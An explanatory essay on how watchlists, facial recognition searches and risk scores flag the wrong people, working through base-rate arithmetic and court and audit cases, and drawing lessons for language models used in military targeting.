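# Wrongful identification by automated systems and its lessons for AI-assisted targeting

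## How automated systems identify the wrong person

Governments and companies use automated systems to pick individuals out of large populations. Airlines compare passengers' names with lists of suspected terrorists. Police forces search databases of photographs for a face from a security camera, benefits agencies score claimants for the likelihood of fraud, and armed forces sift phone records and drone video for people to attack. A flag is any output that singles a person out for attention, such as a name match or a risk score above a cut-off. Sometimes a system flags the wrong person and an official acts on the flag. That person may miss a flight, spend a night in a cell, receive a demand for money he or she never owed, or be killed.

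The error can take two forms. In a mistaken identity, the system or its user takes one person for another, as when two people share a name or look alike. In a wrong label, the system has the right person but attaches a false claim to them, such as "fraudster" or "militant". The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, made this distinction in *Terrorist Watch List Screening* (2006), separating travellers whose names only resembled a name on the government's terrorist watchlist from people whose own names were on it by mistake. The second group, according to AviationPros' *Thousands Misidentified on Terror Watch Lists*, included people who had once belonged on the list and no longer did.

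Mistaken identity and a wrong label need different remedies. A date of birth or passport number will usually clear up a mistaken identity, but it won't correct a wrong label. Carefully checking that the traveller at the desk is the person in the record can even make a false record look better founded. Military usage tends to treat the two errors as one. In remarks from 2018 on CNA's *Larry Lewis* page, Larry Lewis, who studies civilian casualties at the US research organisation, named two main ways in which attacks kill civilians: a strike on a valid target also kills bystanders, or the force wrongly believes its target is valid. "Misidentification" in that second sense covers both a force that mistakes a farmer for a wanted commander and a force that knows who the farmer is but wrongly believes he fights.

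### One-to-one comparison and one-to-many search

*A Tale of Two Errors*, an explainer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how a phone uses a one-to-one comparison to recognise its owner's face. At set-up, the phone turns the owner's face into a mathematical representation called a template. At each later attempt to unlock it, the phone makes a new template and computes a score for how similar the two are. If the score exceeds a set threshold, the phone unlocks. Lowering the threshold lets in more strangers (false positives) and raising it locks the owner out more often (false negatives), so whoever sets it must accept more of one error to get less of the other. NIST suggests that a phone might reasonably admit a random stranger once in 10,000 attempts.

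A one-to-many search compares a face, name or profile with a whole database to find out whose it might be. Most face-search algorithms do this by comparing the face with every stored face. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the chance of at least one false match as 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, where *f* is the false match rate of each comparison and *N* is the number of people in the database. At the phone's rate of 1 in 10,000, a search through 1,000 strangers has just under a 10% chance of a false match, and a search through 10,000 has a 63% chance. A search through a million would produce about 100 false matches. Operators of large databases therefore need far stricter thresholds than phone makers do. A significant minority of search algorithms, NIST notes, adjust their scores to keep the false match rate flat as the database grows, so the formula does not apply to them.

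Some face recognition searches have no effective threshold. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) calls a search "investigation" when the threshold is zero and "identification" when it is above zero. In an investigation, the software returns its closest candidates however poor their scores, even when the person in the picture is not in the database. The system can abstain, or decline to name anyone, only if it has a threshold that a candidate can fail.

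### Base rates and precision

How often a flag is right depends on both the system and how rare the wanted people are. Suppose an agency screens 1,000,000 people, of whom 1,000 belong to the category it seeks. The base rate, the share of the screened population that belongs to the category, is 0.1%. Suppose the system correctly flags 90% of those 1,000 people (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else (its false positive rate).

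The system then correctly flags 900 people (90% of 1,000) and wrongly flags 9,990 (1% of 999,000). Its precision, the share of flagged people who belong to the category, is 900 ÷ 10,890, or 8.3%, so about eleven in twelve flags are wrong.

Now leave the system alone and change only the population:

| Base rate | People in the category | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
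| 0.1% | 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |
| 10% | 100,000 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 90.9% |

The number of false flags barely changes from the top row to the bottom row, but the number of true flags grows a hundredfold, so the tool's flags go from nearly always wrong to nearly always right. A vendor who tests a system on a sample with a high proportion of real offenders can therefore report excellent precision that will disappear when a customer uses the system on the general public.

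The example system has a likelihood ratio (recall divided by the false positive rate) of 90, meaning it is 90 times as likely to flag someone in the category as someone outside it. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, derives the ratio a system needs to reach a given precision. For flags to be right at least half the time, the ratio must be at least (1 − π) ÷ π, where π is the base rate. That is 99 at a base rate of 1% and 999 at 0.1%, the latter about eleven times the example system's ratio.

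Pollanen, a mathematician at Trent University in Canada, applies the formula to the risk scores that US courts use when deciding whether to detain a defendant before trial. In most jurisdictions, between 2% and 5% of released defendants are re-arrested for a violent felony. At a rate of 3%, a "high risk" flag needs a ratio of about 32 to be right half the time. Pollanen estimates that current tools have ratios of roughly 2 to 6, which would make between 6% and 16% of the flags correct. Rescaling the scores to match observed frequencies makes the probabilities more accurate, but it keeps defendants in the same order, so it doesn't improve the tools' ability to distinguish dangerous defendants from harmless ones.

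A flag with low precision can still be useful. In the first row of the table, a flag raises the chance that a person belongs to the category from 0.1% to 8.3%, which is a good reason to take a second look at a passport but a very bad reason to make an arrest. The value of the second look depends on the evidence it uses. A second check with the same recall and false positive rate, but based on entirely separate evidence, would keep 810 of the 900 true flags and only about 100 of the 9,990 false ones, raising precision to 89%. This is why corroboration, meaning evidence about a person that does not derive from the flag itself, is valuable. If the second check relies on the same faulty record as the first, it will keep most of the same false flags and make the agency more confident without giving it any new information.

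"90% accurate" is therefore a nearly useless description. It may refer to recall, which does not show how many innocent people the system flags. It may mean that the system clears 90% of the innocent, which in a population of a million with 1,000 real targets would produce 99,900 false flags. It may refer to precision, meaning that nine flags in ten are right. Or it may mean the share of all decisions, whether to flag or not, that are correct. The example system scores 99% by that last measure, and a system that never flagged anyone would score 99.9%. The question of which measure is meant also applies to the error rate that journalists reported for Lavender, an Israeli system for scoring suspected militants. Evaluators often leave out precision, the figure that would resolve the ambiguity. Pollanen observes that the major validation studies of pretrial tools typically report how well a tool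 ranks people but rarely report its precision at the threshold that courts use.

### Coincidences in large files

Matching many indicators at once is strong evidence against a person only if the agency chose those indicators in advance. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) considers a system that watches 1,000 attributes of each person, such as places, payments and contacts, where an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each one. The chance that an innocent person matches 15 attributes chosen in advance is about 3 in 10^35. But a system may flag anyone who matches *any* 15 of the 1,000. An innocent person matches five on average by chance, and in a city of a million innocent people, about 226 will match at least 15.

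More data can make this much worse. Under the same formula, a system that tracked 2,000 attributes and kept its threshold at 15 would flag about 83,000 of the million. The model simplifies by treating attributes as independent and equally rare. Real attributes cluster; for example, someone who visits one address in a district tends to visit others. Pollanen finds that such correlation makes the screening even more fragile. An agency can raise the threshold as the files grow, but it will then miss more of the people it is looking for.

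The National Research Council warned in *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) that automated searches for terrorists were likely to return many false positives, even in well-managed programmes and especially where the tools were highly automated. Most of the data concern law-abiding people and businesses, so these false positives can invade their privacy.

### How people and data respond to a flag

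A person usually reviews a system's flag before anyone acts on it, and that person can trust the system too much or too little. Automation bias, or overtrust, is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than its reliability warrants, as when a driver follows the satnav onto a road marked "closed". Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's correct advice. For example, a walker who gets soaked once on a day forecast to be dry might ignore the weather app for the rest of the summer, even though it is still more accurate than guessing from the window.

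When targets are rare, a reviewer has reasons both to dismiss flags and to trust the score. In the example above, a reviewer who dismissed every flag unread would be right 92% of the time but would miss all 900 real cases. Spending ten minutes on each flag would take about 1,800 hours, roughly a year of full-time work, so the reviewer would be strongly tempted to trust the score. Experiments can measure how often people actually catch the machine's mistakes.

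Flags can also change the data. In a feedback loop, a system's outputs become its later inputs or training data, so its errors produce data that seem to confirm them. If a parent plays one cartoon song on a video service, the service suggests more, the child clicks on them, and the service counts the clicks as evidence that the account's owner likes cartoons. The consequences are more serious in policing, where officers patrol areas with many past arrests, make more arrests because they are there, and so add to the records used to send them back.

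Heavy surveillance also lowers precision directly. Pollanen models two groups with the same rate of violent offending, in which one group's innocent members have more police contacts on file. A tool that flags anyone whose number of contacts exceeds a threshold will flag more innocent people in the heavily policed group. Pollanen assumes that offenders score the same in both groups, so the extra flags are all false. With one set of illustrative values, precision differs sixfold between the groups. The gap would narrow if offenders in the heavily policed group also had more contacts on file, as they plausibly would.

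### The missing denominator

To measure precision, an investigator needs the number of wrong flags and the total number of flags. The public record seldom includes either. A wrong flag becomes known when the person flagged learns of it, can contest it and finds someone who will listen. A traveller whom border guards stop at every airport can tell that something is wrong. A benefits claimant gets a letter and may be able to appeal. A person who fails a secret risk score may never find out that the score existed, and a person killed because of a wrong flag cannot contest it. The public record therefore covers reversible harm more fully than irreversible harm.

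JURIST's *GAO report highlights terrorism watch list errors* (2006) quotes the auditors as saying that the total number of misidentifications from watchlist screening was "unknown". They had only a partial count. Between December 2003 and January 2006, screeners sent tens of thousands of potential matches to the federal Terrorist Screening Center for further research, and about half turned out to be the wrong person. The auditors added that misidentified people were probably a small fraction of the hundreds of millions whom agencies screened each year. These statements can both be true because the first describes precision among the referred matches, while the second is close to a false positive rate for everyone screened.

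The "half" figure counts only mistaken identities. If the centre confirmed that a traveller was the person on the list, the match counted as correct, even if that person should not have been listed. It was also hard to audit how the list was compiled. According to a summary by the Charity & Security Network, an advocacy group, the Justice Department found in 2009 that the number of people the FBI had nominated to the watchlist was "unknown".

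Documented cases can therefore show how errors arise, and several cases with the same cause are good evidence that the cause is real, but they cannot show how common the errors are. A system with many known victims may make more errors than other systems, or its errors may be better known because the victims survived, were told what had happened and were entitled to a hearing.

### Where a language model enters targeting

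AI-assisted targeting is the use of AI to find, select or rank people or places for attack, with a person formally approving. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) divides military targeting into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and drawing up lists, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. Decision-support software can describe a situation, predict what will happen or recommend an action, and militaries already reportedly use it in the second phase to nominate and prioritise targets. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a fighter, it attacks unless something stops it, whereas a false identification by decision-support software does harm only if a human believes it and acts on it. Officials emphasise this safeguard. The US admiral Brad Cooper wrote in March 2026, "Humans will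 always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). But Blanchard and Bruun warn that automation bias can reduce the human to a passive approver.

A language model is an AI system trained on text, and often images, that reads, summarises, searches and reasons in words. It can affect who ends up on a list without choosing targets. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) point out in *Mind the Gap* that Lavender and its sister systems were not general-purpose models of this kind, but a language model can work alongside such scoring software at several steps before and after the scoring.

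*Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025) describes how the Israeli military used commercial AI services to transcribe, translate and search intercepted calls and messages, then cross-checked the results with its own targeting systems. The military requires an Arabic speaker to check translations, but one intelligence officer told the reporters about targeting mistakes based on incorrect machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew. Such an error is likely to mislabel a correctly identified person by attributing to them words they never said.

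A language model can also summarise documents and link records. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes language-model tools in the US military's main AI targeting software that answer questions in plain language, analyse documents and propose courses of action. A former technology chief of the programme said that such models can take in thousands of detections from image-recognition software and find patterns in them over time. Much of the public information about these tools comes from the contractor's own documents and demonstrations, which explain what the tools are for but include little about how often they err. If a model links two people's records because their names look alike when transliterated, every later step will rely on the mistaken identity.

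Finally, an automated system can rank targets. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that commanders could use Maven with Anthropic's model Claude to generate target lists by category, including "senior commander", and order them by strategic importance within minutes. An officer at the end of this process sees a name, a summary and a position on a list. If the summary depends on one mistranslated sentence, the officer has to go back to the original recording to discover it. Mednick and colleagues report that this takes an extra step in the Israeli system.

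## Terrorist watchlists and no-fly name matches

An airline clerk who checks in a passenger on the US terrorist watchlist knows even less than an officer reading a target summary. The clerk sees the name match and instructions for handling it, but the reasons for the listing are in a classified database that neither the clerk nor the passenger can open.

The government built the watchlist after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025) describes how a name gets onto it. An intelligence or law enforcement agency nominates someone. If the suspicion concerns international terrorism, the nomination goes through the National Counterterrorism Center, which keeps the classified reasons and passes on the identifying details. The FBI handles purely domestic cases. Both routes end at the Terrorist Screening Center, an office run by the FBI, which accepts or rejects the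 nomination. (The FBI renamed it the Threat Screening Center in March 2025.)

The usual test for putting someone on a terrorist watchlist is "reasonable suspicion", meaning specific facts from which an official could sensibly infer that the person is or has been involved in terrorism. A criminal conviction requires far more. The executive branch wrote the test itself. Between 2004 and 2007 each agency used its own test, according to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, in *Ibrahim v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2019).

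The No Fly List is a subset of the watchlist. To put someone on it, officials must also believe that the person poses a threat of attacking an aircraft, the US homeland or a US government facility abroad, or is willing and able to commit violent terrorism elsewhere. People on the Selectee List can fly after extra screening. Others on the watchlist may notice nothing until they apply for a visa or a security clearance, or a police officer runs their name during a traffic stop.

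### False matches to correct entries

Many false alarms occur when a traveller has a name similar to that of a suspect who is correctly listed. A screener who gets a possible match phones the Screening Center, where staff compare the traveller's details with the record.

The centre logged more than 99,000 of these calls between December 2003 and May 2007. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General reported in 2007 that 53.4% of them concerned the person in the record and 43.4%, or about 43,000, did not. Staff could not settle the rest. Agencies were then screening roughly 270 million people a month, so if that volume held throughout, the false positive rate was about four per million checks, even though only slightly more than half of the calls were correct matches. Like GAO's earlier count, these figures cover only mistaken identities.

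TransUnion, one of the three big American credit bureaus, ran a much cruder check. It sold businesses an alert for customers who might be on the Treasury Department's list of terrorists, drug traffickers and others with whom Americans may not trade. The software compared only first and last names, although credit files normally include a date of birth. In 2011 a California car dealer saw the alert on Sergio Ramirez's credit report and refused to sell him a car. Researchers now test language models on this kind of sanctions screening.

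Ramirez sued on behalf of a class of 8,185 people whose files carried the alert during seven months of that year. No true match among them emerged in the litigation. TransUnion argued that its alert had called each person only a "potential" match, which was literally correct but did not help Ramirez at the dealership. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that only the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to outside businesses could claim damages for the alerts. The majority held that the other 6,332 had suffered no concrete injury from a misleading alert that sat unread in a file. Under American law, a person may therefore be unable to claim damages for a false flag until someone else has seen it.

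Airlines once matched passengers against watchlists themselves, each with its own software and often with little more than a name. In 2009 and 2010, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) phased in a programme called Secure Flight, under which the government took over the matching and required every passenger's full name, date of birth and sex.

A rough calculation shows how much a birth date helps to rule out false matches. Suppose 1,000 innocent travellers share a suspect's name and their birth dates are spread evenly over 60 years. If the full date must match, the chance that at least one of them matches is under 5%. If the suspect's record gives only a year of birth, about 17 will match.

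People whom the system still wrongly matches to a suspect can apply to the Department of Homeland Security's redress programme, DHS TRIP. If the programme confirms the error, the TSA adds the traveller to a Cleared List. The traveller can then enter a seven-digit redress number when booking, which GAO says should prevent further delays from the same mistake. Customs officers have a similar override for people they have wrongly stopped at the border.

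All this depends on the suspect's record being complete. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General examined 56 open FBI cases in *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Terrorist Watchlist Nomination Practices* (2009). In 12 of them, the agent found a new official identifier, such as a passport number, after nominating the suspect. In eight of those 12, the agent never added it to the watchlist. Many agents did not know that the list fed the databases screeners use, so they saw little point in sending an update.

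Secure Flight also did nothing about wrong labels, except to make wrongly listed people easier to stop.

### Entries that should not exist

The watchlist grew from about 150,000 records in April 2004 to 724,442 three years later, according to *Watching the Watchlist*, Glenn Fine's 2007 Senate testimony as inspector general. Those 724,442 records covered some 300,000 people.

For the 2007 audit, Fine's office tested 105 records that had already passed the Screening Center's routine quality checks and found errors or inconsistencies in 38% of them. In 35 of the records, identifying details differed from one database to another. Seven had not reached all the screening systems they should have, and five had the wrong instructions for handling the person. Such errors can get a stranger stopped or let a real suspect through. The auditors were testing the accuracy of the data, so the 38% doesn't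 measure how many of the people were innocent.

In July 2006 a White House committee issued guidance on how to apply the No Fly List criteria correctly. The Screening Center then conducted a special review of all 71,872 No Fly records and concluded that the list should shrink to 34,230. It recommended moving 22,412 records to the Selectee List and found that another 5,086 did not need to be on either list. The inspector general's office checked 15 of the reviewed records and found no errors, which is a small sample but a sharp contrast with the routine checks. Routine reviewers had a few days' training, and some read all the documents behind a record while others read only a summary.

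For the 2009 audit, the inspector general's office checked whether the FBI took people off the watchlist when it closed their cases, as its policy generally required. The office sampled 85 closed cases from three field offices and found that the FBI had handled 17 correctly. In seven, the person was still on the list against policy. In the other 61, the FBI had removed the person late, after 60 days on average. Screeners encountered nine of those 61 people a total of 13 times when they should have been off the list, and at least once mistook someone else for one of them.

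The best-known finding from that audit is that 35% of the 68,669 identities the FBI had supplied to the watchlist, or nearly 24,000, were tied to cases with no current terrorism classification. The American Civil Liberties Union, a campaigning group, reported this under the headline *FBI Inspector General Reports 35 Percent Error Rate On Terror Watchlist*. The headline overstated the finding, because some of the cases merely carried an out-of-date code. When the auditors checked 101 people with such entries at the three field offices, the FBI was still investigating 39 of them or could otherwise justify listing them. It removed 59, who had stayed on the list for an average of 1,112 days after their cases closed. Two of the 59 were dead, and screeners had encountered ten of the 59 a total of 49 times.

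If those 101 people were typical, about a fifth of the FBI's 68,669 entries were unjustified. Three offices are a weak basis for a national estimate, but a separate check of 39 headquarters records found 31 in which the case was closed or the FBI could not determine why the person was on the list.

The FBI had also passed on names that it had never assessed. One official estimated that since 2002 its fingerprint division had nominated about 50,000 people detained by the US military in Afghanistan and Iraq. The division saw its role as passing on the Defense Department's judgements. The National Counterterrorism Center, which received the names next, worried about how little information came with them and who was responsible for them. Anyone who later found the same detainee in several databases might have mistaken the repeated entries for corroboration, even though each database had copied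 the same unexamined claim.

The audit also found that in 32 of 216 terrorism investigations, or 15%, the FBI had not nominated suspects whom its own policy required it to list. An agency that fears missing a terrorist has a strong reason to keep doubtful names on the list, and the people harmed seldom know whom to complain to. Things had improved by 2014, but Courthouse News reported that a follow-up audit that year found the FBI still took about 78 days to remove people who were not under investigation after deciding they posed no threat.

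### Rahinah Ibrahim

Rahinah Ibrahim's lawsuit showed in unusual detail how a bad watchlist entry affects a person, which audits that count such entries do not show. Ibrahim was a Malaysian doctoral student in construction engineering at Stanford University. In November 2004, Kevin Kelley, an FBI agent in San Jose, filled in a watchlist form about her.

The form listed six databases with a tick box beside each. Under its heading, a tick meant a recommendation that the subject *not* be entered into that database. Kelley thought it meant the opposite, so he ticked the four databases where he wanted her name and left the No Fly List and a border inspection database blank. As a result, he nominated her only to the two he had meant to leave out. If he had ticked nothing, her name would have gone to every appropriate list under the form's instructions.

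On 2 January 2005 Ibrahim arrived at San Francisco airport with her 14-year-old daughter, on her way to present her research at a conference in Hawaii. She was recovering from surgery and had asked for a wheelchair. Airline staff found her name on the No Fly List and called the police, who handcuffed her and held her in a cell for about two hours. An official then told her that her name was off the list. The next day someone at the airport told her that her name was on the list, but the airline let her fly. In March, when she tried to return to Stanford from a visit to Malaysia, airline staff in Kuala Lumpur would not let her board. The State Department had revoked her student visa in January, citing a law that bars suspected terrorists.

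Ibrahim asked the TSA to review her case. Almost a year later, after she had sued, it replied that it had corrected any records that needed correcting, but it did not say whether there had been any. In 2009 she applied for a visa to attend proceedings in the lawsuit, and a consular officer refused it, writing "(Terrorist)" beside the legal ground for the refusal.

The case came to trial in December 2013. Government lawyers conceded that Ibrahim was no threat to national security. According to the Ninth Circuit, the government had known from the start that her No Fly listing was a mistake. A government error kept Ibrahim's other daughter, a US citizen due to testify, off her flight from Kuala Lumpur. Officials quickly corrected the error, but she missed the trial.

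Every system that stopped Ibrahim had identified her correctly, so checking her date of birth would not have helped. Kelley's mistake on the form explains only part of what happened. Even if he had filled it in as he intended, he would have nominated her for extra airport screening and for lists shared with Canada and Australia. The appeals court could not learn why the FBI had first taken an interest in her. The trial judge thought it plausible that agents had interviewed her because of her origins and religion, but did not decide the point.

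Ibrahim could fight for so long only because a law firm took the case unpaid, hoping to recover its fees if she won. The trial court cut the firm's claim by almost 90%, to just over $400,000. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit threw out that award as inadequate by eight votes to three, Courthouse News reported. The Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal that October (SCOTUSblog, *Department of Homeland Security v. Ibrahim*, 2019), nearly 15 years after Kelley filled in the form.

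### Secrecy and redress

The government generally refuses to confirm or deny whether someone is on the watchlist. According to GAO, it argues that disclosure could expose the sources and methods behind an investigation and prompt a suspect to change behaviour, avoid detection or destroy evidence. This argument is serious because, if anyone could ask, the members of a terrorist cell could each apply and find out which of them the FBI had noticed. It is weakest for the No Fly List, since a person whom airlines repeatedly turn away can guess the reason.

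Courts have accepted part of the argument. In Ibrahim's case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order for Relief* (2014), upheld the state secrets privilege for nearly all the classified documents she sought, but rejected most of the government's other claims to withhold unclassified ones. The government had said at least twice that neither side could rely on secret evidence. Shortly before trial, it asked the judge, William Alsup, to dismiss the case because the secrets were central to it. Alsup refused because the request came late and contradicted the government's earlier statements, and because it was not certain that Ibrahim needed the secrets to win. She won without them, although Alsup had to clear the public from the courtroom at least ten times.

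An expert witness for Ibrahim pointed out in Just Security that her case was easy in one respect, because the error was blatant and the government eventually admitted that she posed no threat. Courts have a much harder time helping someone whom the government still suspects on evidence that the person cannot see. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), a federal judge in Oregon held that the redress process for the No Fly List was unconstitutional because it gave travellers no meaningful way to contest a listing. In response, the government agreed to tell US citizens and permanent residents whether they were on the list and, where it could, why. The government has had more success defending the wider watchlist. In *Elhady v. Kable* (2021), the appeals court in Virginia ruled that delays and searches at borders and airports did not entitle listed Americans to additional procedural protections. In *FBI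 v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the government could not end a lawsuit merely by taking the plaintiff off the No Fly List and promising not to relist him based on the information it then had.

GAO reports that US citizens, nationals and permanent residents sent about 20,000 inquiries to DHS TRIP, the redress program for travellers, between December 2021 and September 2023. Only 289 concerned the watchlist. In 21 of those, the system had mistaken the traveller for someone else. The other 268 people were on the list, and officials removed 88 of them and moved nine to a less restrictive category.

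Among these complaints, wrong or outdated entries outnumbered mistaken identities by more than four to one. That fits the idea that birth dates and redress numbers had resolved most of the confusion over names but had not fixed errors in the entries themselves. These figures don't give an error rate for the whole list, because people who complain are not a random sample and a removal can mean that circumstances changed after a justified listing. The next stage for people on the No Fly List, asking for the reasons, is slow. Nine people asked during the same period, and by its end officials had downgraded one of them and the other eight cases were still open.

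In a confidential version of its report in March 2025, GAO made 24 recommendations to seven agencies, and each agency agreed to those it received. By August 2025 the agencies had carried out one. The unfinished recommendations included that the National Counterterrorism Center review its nominations of Americans every year and set deadlines for removing people, and that the agencies jointly set deadlines for answering complaints, which the inspector general had already asked for in 2007. In a later report on police use of the watchlist, GAO recommended that the FBI find out how consistently state and local officers report their encounters with listed people, so the count of matches may be incomplete.

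### Foreign students' records in 2025

In spring 2025 US immigration officials ran the names of about 1.3 million foreign students through the National Crime Information Center, the FBI database that police query at traffic stops. An Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) official told a federal court in Washington that the search had produced about 6,400 hits and that a team of 10 to 20 people had worked on it. ICE then terminated several thousand students' records in SEVIS, the system that tracks their permission to study. These students faced having to stop classes or work, and feared arrest.

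A hit in that database can mean a serious conviction or an arrest without a conviction. Akshar Patel, a student in Texas, had once been charged with reckless driving, but prosecutors dropped the charge. His name was among 734 on a spreadsheet that ICE sent to the State Department, where an official replied within a day, instructing ICE to terminate them all. In most known cases, as in Patel's, officials had the right student but drew an unwarranted conclusion from the record. The number of the 6,400 hits that belonged to someone else with a similar name is not public.

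A police officer who gets a watchlist hit is supposed to phone the Screening Center before treating the driver as a suspect. In the centre's early years, these calls cleared more than two in five of the people checked. The procedure in Patel's case had no such step. The judge, Ana Reyes, said officials could have avoided the whole affair if someone had paused to look at the individual records.

Universities noticed the terminations in SEVIS and told their students, who sued across the country. Judges in dozens of cases ordered the government to restore records, and in late April it announced that it would restore them generally. The students got an answer in weeks rather than the nine years Ibrahim waited, largely because they knew their records had been terminated.

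## Arrests after false facial recognition matches

Detectives who run a face search start with a picture of a stranger, and the software supplies names. If they pick the wrong person, they may build a case against someone who has never been to the city where the crime took place. Lawyers, journalists and courts have identified at least 16 people whom American police wrongly arrested after such a mistake.

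### From photograph to warrant

The search begins with a probe image, often a still from a security camera. The software converts the face into a template and compares it with the templates in a database of mugshots, driving licence photographs or both. It then lists the people with the highest similarity scores. The list can include hundreds of people.

An examiner or detective reviews the candidates and picks the one who seems to fit. Police often then put that person's photograph in a lineup with "fillers", people they know to be innocent, and show it to a witness. If the witness chooses the candidate, a detective can cite both the match and the witness's choice in an application for an arrest warrant. A judge decides whether this evidence establishes probable cause, the reasonable grounds that American law requires for an arrest.

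A facial recognition search without a similarity threshold always returns a top match, even if no photograph in the database closely resembles the probe image. If the culprit is not in the database, the top match is the innocent person whose photograph looks most like the probe.

Larger databases make the problem worse. The St Louis system holds more than 250,000 mugshots, according to The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025). Florida's statewide system, FACES, held over 38.5 million images in 2022. Suppose, for illustration, that one stranger's photograph in a million would score 93 or more out of 100 against a particular probe. A search in St Louis would then have about a 22% chance of finding at least one such stranger, while a search in Florida would find about 38. Police want large databases because the culprit is more likely to be in them, but when he is absent, the closest lookalike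 among 38 million photographs will usually resemble him more than the closest among 250,000, which makes the false match more convincing.

The score in a "93% match" measures how similar two templates are, not the probability that two photographs show the same person. The developer chooses the scale, which in some systems runs from 0 to 1,000. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on behalf of a Florida man named Robert Dillon, makes this point about the 93% score that led to his arrest. Turning a score into a probability takes the same arithmetic as before, so an officer would need to know how often strangers reach that score, how many photographs the software searched and how likely the culprit was to be among them. In the Florida example, if the culprit was in the database and scored above 93, he would be one of about 39 people who did. If he was not in the database, none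 of the people who scored above 93 would be the culprit.

A facial recognition system can report a perfect match and still identify the wrong person. In Reno, Nevada, a casino's system flagged a gambler named Jason Killinger as a "100 percent match" for someone else, Futurism reported, and a police officer put him under arrest for 12 hours.

### Test photographs and street footage

The best software makes very few mistakes on good photographs. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a face recognition supplier, announced in August that it had ranked first in all of NIST's latest one-to-many mugshot tests, including a search through 12 million identities. It also cut its errors on visa and border photographs by more than 40% compared with its 2025 entry. These rankings and relative gains don't show how often a police search would identify the wrong person.

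Most police probes are also much worse than the test photographs. NIST cautioned in 2020 that its low error rates came mostly from excellent mugshots, taken of cooperative sitters with an attendant present. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) also used harder sets, including 200,000 side views and 3.2 million webcam images. But a detective may have only a face turned away from the camera, half in shadow or partly covered by a mask. A blurred probe contains less of the detail that distinguishes faces, so the culprit's mugshot may score no higher than a stranger's.

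Katie Kinsey of the Policing Project at New York University told the Post that nobody had independently tested the software as police typically use it, with poor images and an officer choosing one candidate from a list. Laboratory studies have found that even professional face examiners make many errors when making such choices.

### Robert Williams in Detroit

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from an expensive shop. Michigan's software had returned hundreds of possible matches for a face in the shop's surveillance video, and a trained state examiner had picked Williams from them. In a 2023 deposition, she explained that she had "loved his facial hair growth pattern". She also cited the thickness of his lips and cheeks and the visible whites of his eyes. Two men can share all of these features, especially when software has already selected them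 for their resemblance to the thief.

Detroit police then included Williams's photograph in a lineup shown to a security contractor who had seen the thief only on the video. The identifications by the software, the examiner and the contractor were therefore all based on the same footage, and none used other evidence about where Williams had been. The police held Williams for about 30 hours.

The mistake itself is well established. In June 2024 the city paid Williams $300,000 and agreed to change how its officers use face searches.

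### Kimberlee Williams in Maryland

Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother unconnected to the Detroit case, spent six months in jail over bank frauds in a state she had never visited. The detailed public account comes from her lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Yu and Wessler, who published it in April 2026 when they wrote to three Maryland police departments on her behalf.

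In December 2019 and January 2020, someone impersonated account holders at bank branches in three Maryland counties and withdrew thousands of dollars. A bank investigator sent a picture of the suspect to Crimedex, a national email list of police and private investigators. A recipient ran the picture through face recognition software and replied with Williams's name and photograph.

The bank investigator told police in the first county that facial recognition had identified Williams, but not who had run the search or how. The investigator gave police in the other two counties even less information, writing that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the first county's case. One search by an unnamed person thus looked like two pieces of evidence, a recognition and an existing criminal investigation. Repeated watchlist entries about the same detainee could mislead in the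 same way.

Detectives compared the pictures and thought the two women looked alike. According to Yu and Wessler, the detectives did not investigate a name on one of the fraudulent cheques or check whether Williams could have been in Maryland, although her social media posts from those weeks showed Oklahoma locations. The lawyers also say that police hid the face search from the court when they applied for warrants.

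Guards at a military base in Oklahoma discovered the warrants in June 2021, when Williams accompanied her daughter on a food delivery. She was held in Oklahoma and then in two Maryland counties. After prosecutors dropped the last charges, the jail released her in mid-December with no phone, no money and no way home. The dropped charges support her claim of mistaken identity. Claims about what the detectives knew, and whether they deliberately kept it from the court, remain unproven.

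### Robert Dillon in Florida

On the night of 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. In August 2024, police arrested Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers. His lawsuit describes the steps between the incident and his arrest in unusual detail, but the account is one-sided and untested at trial.

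According to the ACLU, an officer used a mobile phone to photograph surveillance footage on a computer screen, and the pictures were dark and blurred. The lawyers believe a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office used these pictures for the face search. The sergeant reported that Dillon was "a 93% match on facial features". The lawyers say there is no sign that the investigating officer asked how many other candidates the search had returned or how they had scored.

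The officer called Dillon the same day. Dillon said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. He recalls that the officer replied, "I'm convinced it's you."

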